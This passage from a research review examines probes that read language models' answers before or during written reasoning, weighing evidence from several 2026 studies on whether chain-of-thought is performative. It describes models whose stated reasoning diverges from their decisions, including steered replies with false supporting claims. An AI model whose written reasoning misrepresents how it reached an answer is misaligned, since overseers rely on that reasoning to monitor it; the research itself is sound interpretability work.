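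Ashok and May used such probes to save computation. They used a separate set of questions to find how confident a probe had to be for its predictions to match the model's answers at least 90% of the time. When the probe was that confident, the system returned the probe's answer immediately. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation as usual. Across 27 datasets, including sentiment and fact-checking tasks, this reduced computation by 65% on average. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average and fell by at most 1.4 points.

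The rise in accuracy means the probes were sometimes right where the model, after writing its explanation, would have been wrong. A probe that perfectly predicted the model's answers would have left accuracy unchanged, because it would have repeated the model's mistakes. Ashok and May also found that on most datasets, the probe's mismatches with the model's answers tended to occur on questions the model got wrong. A probe that reads the correct answer would produce both results.

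The evidence isn't conclusive. Some of the gains may be noise, and hard questions could make the model's answers both inaccurate and difficult to predict. The explanation may also have led the model away from an answer it initially favoured, in which case the probe would have read that first answer correctly. Scoring the probe on the model's errors alone would help decide between these possibilities.

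Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, but the probes' accuracy was near random. They suggest that the task requires information the model doesn't have. If the model had information showing that its answer was wrong, it might have given a different one.

A linear probe for errors could also fail for a simpler reason. On a two-option question, the model is wrong whenever its choice differs from the correct answer, and a linear probe can't detect that mismatch by adding signals for the two answers with fixed weights, even if both answers are perfectly readable. Training two probes and checking whether they disagree, as Sun and colleagues did with their additions, avoids this problem.

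## Answers read before and during written reasoning

Ashok and May's probes could often predict a model's answer before it had explained itself. Some researchers conclude that models settle on an answer first, then write reasoning to justify it. If they are right, the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. But a probe that reads the correct answer, rather than the model's own, would also predict the model's answer before any reasoning whenever the model goes on to answer correctly. The claim therefore depends on what such probes read when the model is wrong or changes its answer.

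### Probes at the last token before reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Logic: does a statement fit a description of, for example, three books on a shelf?
- Social: is an action acceptable?
- Sports: is a sentence about sport plausible?

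Each task had 500 training questions and 500 test questions. The prompt included four worked examples of reasoning and assigned "yes" and "no" to the letters A and B at random. The researchers labelled each final answer as "yes" or "no", not by its letter, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. The probe's direction ran from the average hidden state before a "no" to the average before a "yes". Its score for a new question was the cosine similarity between that direction and the hidden state.

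The table shows the AUROC of the best layer's probe on the test questions, with the model's accuracy after reasoning in brackets.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logic | Social | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (77.2%) | 0.688 (62.2%) | 0.996 (81.2%) | 0.924 (76.4%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (87.8%) | 0.878 (89.6%) | 0.996 (88.6%) | 0.956 (89.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (67.2%) | 0.707 (67.6%) | 0.993 (85.4%) | 0.808 (74.2%) |
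| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (78.8%) | 0.690 (83.2%) | 0.998 (86.6%) | 0.903 (81.0%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (87.0%) | 0.778 (88.6%) | 0.998 (86.4%) | 0.961 (87.0%) |

The probes did worst on Logic, where reasoning helped the models most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on this task from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out their answers to Logic questions while reasoning, but on the other tasks usually have an answer before they start.

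### What a reader of the correct answer could score

If a model's "yes" and "no" answers are equally accurate, a probe that outputs only the correct answer has an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy. Of the 20 probes, 17 scored higher than that. The exceptions were the Logic probes for Gemma 2 9B and the two larger Qwen models.

A graded probe that reads the correct answer can score at most 1 − e², where e is the model's error rate, if it misranks only the pairs in which both of the model's answers are wrong. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 32.8% of the Anachronisms questions wrong, so the limit is 0.892, but its probe scored 0.988. All ten probes for Anachronisms and Social exceed their limits, and all ten for Logic and Sports fall below theirs.

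The same reasoning gives a minimum for a probe's AUROC on the errors alone. Even if every pair it misranks is one in which both answers are wrong,

AUROC on errors ≥ 1 − (1 − overall AUROC)/e²

For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Anachronisms, the minimum is 0.89. A probe that reads the correct answer would score 0. Across the ten Anachronisms and Social probes, the minimum ranges from 0.67 to almost 1, so these probes seem to follow the model's answer even when it is wrong.

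These figures are approximate because Cox and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" answers. If nearly all of a model's errors are "yes" answers, or nearly all are "no" answers, few pairs have both answers wrong and the limit rises. For example, a graded reader of the correct answer could reach 0.988 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B if 40% of the model's "yes" answers and only 3% of its "no" answers were wrong. Small models can favour one answer this strongly, but lopsided errors are unlikely to explain all ten results. The limits would also rise if the accuracy figures count unreadable replies as wrong.

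Cox and colleagues don't score their probes on the models' errors, and they suggest future work on failures caused by an early wrong answer. They also don't compare the probes with a classifier that reads only the question, which might predict many of the same errors.

On Logic, the results don't show whether the probe reads the model's answer or the correct one. Qwen 2.5 3B was right on 83.2% of the questions, so when scored against the model's answers, a probe that perfectly read the correct answer would get about 0.83, and one that perfectly read the model's answer would get 1. The probe scored 0.690, which suggests that neither answer was easy to read before the model reasoned.

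### Whether the early answer is final

A model may favor one answer before it reasons and give a different one afterward. To test this, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct replies for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with "...". In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed at most 20% of its answers. This means the model didn't need its written reasoning to reach the same answer on most of these questions.

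In another test, GPT-5 edited the reasoning to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The models then changed between 52% and 78% of their answers on Anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, and between 10% and 38% on Social. The probe may therefore have read an answer that the model would normally give but could still change.

Steering gives some evidence that the probe's direction affects the answer. Cox and colleagues added this direction to the hidden state at every token after the prompt, increasing the strength in steps until the replies became unreadable. The baseline was a random direction of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. At high strength, random directions changed about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model were guessing. The probe's direction always changed more answers than the random ones did, and the gap was largest in Gemma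 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where random directions had less effect.

After steering, some replies contained false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the reasoning was correct but the answer didn't follow from it. In one of these, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that the false supporting claims show that the model could still reason, and that the mismatched answers show that the direction can change the answer without changing the reasoning.

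But many of the changed replies were incoherent. GPT-5-mini classified 108 of a random sample of 200 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it towards "yes" or "no" at that point rather than altered an earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would separate these possibilities.

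The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its probes scored above 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even there steering had almost no effect beyond the random baseline.

Other studies also find that the role of written reasoning depends on the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when models are given altered reasoning, they tend to ignore it and answer correctly on easy tasks, but follow it on hard tasks even when it is wrong. Across 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the analysis could explain, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. The Anachronisms result doesn't fit this pattern well, because the models there barely needed their reasoning but often followed a misleading version.

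In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after the first step of reasoning on school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available at that point, so the models probably hadn't solved the problems yet. The test counted only correct answers, so it doesn't rule out an early wrong one.

### Easy and hard questions

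In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they worked through four-option questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

They compared three ways of predicting the model's final answer partway through its reasoning:

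- A probe read the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
- In forced answering, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
- A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

The probe used attention, meaning it learned which tokens to give the most weight. Averaged over all points in R1's reasoning on the easier questions, its prediction matched the model's final answer 88.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for an ordinary linear probe on a single token. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%.

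On the easier questions, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, well before Gemini could identify an answer in the text. On the harder questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For R1, it was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. They call the reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has, in their view, reached a confident answer.

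Boppana and colleagues trained the probes to predict the model's own final answer, but the contrast between easy and hard questions doesn't show which answer the probes read. A probe for the correct answer would also do well on easy questions, where the model is usually right. It would do worse on hard ones, both because the correct answer is harder to recover and because the model gives it less often. They don't report the probes' accuracy separately for questions the model got wrong.

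Forced answering is better evidence here because the model actually gives an answer. If it gives the same answer before and after reasoning, it could evidently reach that answer without the reasoning. But forcing an answer may cause the model to choose one when it would otherwise have remained undecided.

When the researchers used the probes to save computation, they scored the predictions against the correct answer instead of the model's own. They stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and took its prediction as the answer. For R1 on the easier questions, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. However, a probe that reads the correct answer would do at least as well on this test as one that reads the model's answer. In one of the tests with GPT-OSS, the probe was right more often than the model's finished reasoning,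 so it must sometimes have predicted the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one.

One of their examples, however, suggests that the probe does not read only the correct answer. Asked about a line of Python 3 code, R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and so did the probe. At step 38 of its reasoning, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both answers changed. This is a single case, though, and by the time the probe's answer changed, the probe could read the correction in the text.

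Smaller models in the R1 family gave weaker early signals. The probes' average accuracy on the easier questions was 55.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 73.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that small models have to reason more to reach an answer. Small models also make more errors, which would lower the accuracy of any probe that partly reads the correct answer.

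Han and colleagues tried to reproduce the early result with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, using a probe that saw only 64 tokens at a time. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter correctly 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. By the end, it was correct 91.5% of the time. They don't think their findings contradict the early result, because both their model and their probe were weaker.

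### The next word and the final answer

A model that considers several options will name some that it later rejects. Just before it names one, its hidden state has to help produce that name, so a probe may read the upcoming word rather than the final answer. The two can differ even when the model makes no mistake.

Han and colleagues tested this mainly on DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears in the same role, so no surface feature marks the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of them with written reasoning. Before the model began reasoning, a probe identified the model's final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than chance.

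The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, its accuracy had fallen back to 39%. We would expect this pattern from a probe that reads the next word.

The researchers then looked at 353 correct runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before naming the right one. Just before Qwen named the wrong candidate, probes predicted that candidate with 96.6% accuracy but the final answer with only 22.1%, close to chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 86.7% and 24.0%. The Qwen result held from layer 20 to layer 32, the last one, so it wasn't limited to the layer that produces the next token.

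A probe might have missed a final answer that was present in the hidden states. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the answer to those states and retrained the probe. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy in Qwen to 31.7%. The probe would therefore have detected a natural signal of the same form and strength, but the model may represent its answer in another form.

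In an exploratory test, the researchers also replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the one before another candidate's name. The model then wrote the second name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed only 0.5% of the time. So a model's next word can change without affecting the answer it eventually gives.

The order reversed when Qwen3-8B answered four-option questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and the probes read all the reasoning so far. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next letter mentioned beat its own baseline by only 23.0. The model, task, probe and choice of tokens all differed from those in the puzzle experiment. Han and colleagues tried to find out which difference mattered, but some of the probes failed to train.

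This second experiment included questions that the model got wrong, which allows a direct test of the two targets. On the 102 wrong answers, the probe for the final answer matched:

- the model's answer 79.8% of the time;
- the correct answer 11.5% of the time;
- another option 8.7% of the time.

A probe that only ruled out the correct option would match the model's answer 33% of the time. The score is also well above the 60% rate at which pairs of models chose the same wrong option in Kim and colleagues' four-option data, though the models differ and some questions are more misleading than others. Kirin's probe, by contrast, usually chose the correct option when the model was wrong. It read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning in a much smaller model, and that model may not have reached an answer by then.

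The MMLU probe could read much more of the reasoning, including text that already favoured the wrong option. On 242 questions, Han and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy was 73.1% before the model first mentioned its final answer and 90.0% after, so the probe didn't depend entirely on seeing the letter. They don't give these figures separately for wrong answers, and earlier reasoning can reveal a preference without naming a letter. The 79.8% is therefore good evidence that the probe follows the model's answer, but not that the model had settled on that answer before reasoning.

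Even when a model makes no mistake, the option it chooses is also distinct from the letter it writes. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters in questions that models answered without written reasoning, and found that the chosen option was readable before its letter. Boppana and colleagues' probes predict a letter, and their prompts always label the options A to D in order. Applying the same shuffle without retraining the probes would show whether the early signal they found concerns the letter or the option's place in the list.

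Separating these targets still leaves out the model's own answer, which matters most here. Wong and colleagues trained a direction for the correct option on science questions, and it also picked out the right colour perfectly when the prompt stated it, in the middle and late layers of both models. But on those colour questions, the correct option is also the one already mentioned, and a model that copies colours reliably will output it too. Shuffling the letters on questions a model gets wrong would separate all of these.

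### Correct answers that first read as wrong

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In 210 runs with various instructions, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. Nine of the ten correct answers came after extended reasoning.

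Jo read the hidden states with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary words about another model's activations. The oracle had no training on this task. Jo asked it whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" on only 17% of unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, so a "walk" answer is more informative than a "drive" answer.

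Just before the recommendation, the oracle output "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of the 6 runs that ended in "drive". Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrides it. If so, a probe could disagree with the model's final answer because it had correctly read an earlier preference.

However, the correct runs cast doubt on that interpretation of the oracle. In at least five of the six, the model had already finished its extended reasoning when Jo took the measurement, so any change in its answer should have happened by then. An oracle that read either the model's decision or the correct answer should have said "drive". The oracle is a version of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always gets this question wrong, so it may have recovered the question from the activations and answered "walk" itself.

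Jo checked whether the oracle was just repeating nearby words. Eight of the short passages it read contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", and it still output "walk" for five of them. This makes copying unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the oracle was answering the question itself. A useful control would be to ask about the same short distance in a case where walking is right, using a model that answers both versions correctly.

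The sample is also tiny, so the 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 6 runs from 44% to 97%. The results also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. When the passage included the recommendation, the oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked the open question "What answer is this model going to give?"

### The situation and the decision

A model can understand a situation before it decides what to do about it, and *Why2Speak* trains separate sets of probes for the understanding and the decision. Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to intervene or stay silent. Each conversation has one of five kinds of gap to fill, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. One set of probes predicts the kind of gap, which the conversation determines before the model responds, and the other predicts the model's own decision.

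| Probe target | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision (AUROC) | 0.664 | 0.976 | 0.631 from the input text alone |
| Type of gap (balanced accuracy) | 0.506 | 0.335 | about 0.29 with shuffled labels |

The type of gap was easiest to read before the reasoning and harder by the end. Until late in the reasoning, the hidden state predicted the decision barely better than the conversation's text did. Three-quarters of the way through, the AUROC was still at most 0.68.

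The late score of 0.976 is hard to interpret because the reasoning may already state the decision by then, and the text-only comparison covers only the conversation, not the reasoning. On full rather than shortened conversations, the hidden state before reasoning had a modest advantage over the text, so some early preference may exist in the full conversations.

In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that copy's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The probing method can therefore detect a decision at that point when the model is about to act on one.

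*Why2Speak* also tests probes on a disagreement set, this time for the reason behind the decision. The researchers trained probes on cases where the true type of gap matched the type the model named in its reasoning, then tested them on 89 cases where the two differed. Before the reasoning, the probes matched the true type 34.8% of the time and the stated type 25.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After the reasoning, they matched the true type 20.2% of the time and the stated type 40.4%.

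The probes matched the stated reason only after the model had written it, so they may just have been reading the text. The labels are also unreliable. GPT-5 identified the type of reason stated, and two people who labelled 120 of the same explanations agreed with each other on only 38%.
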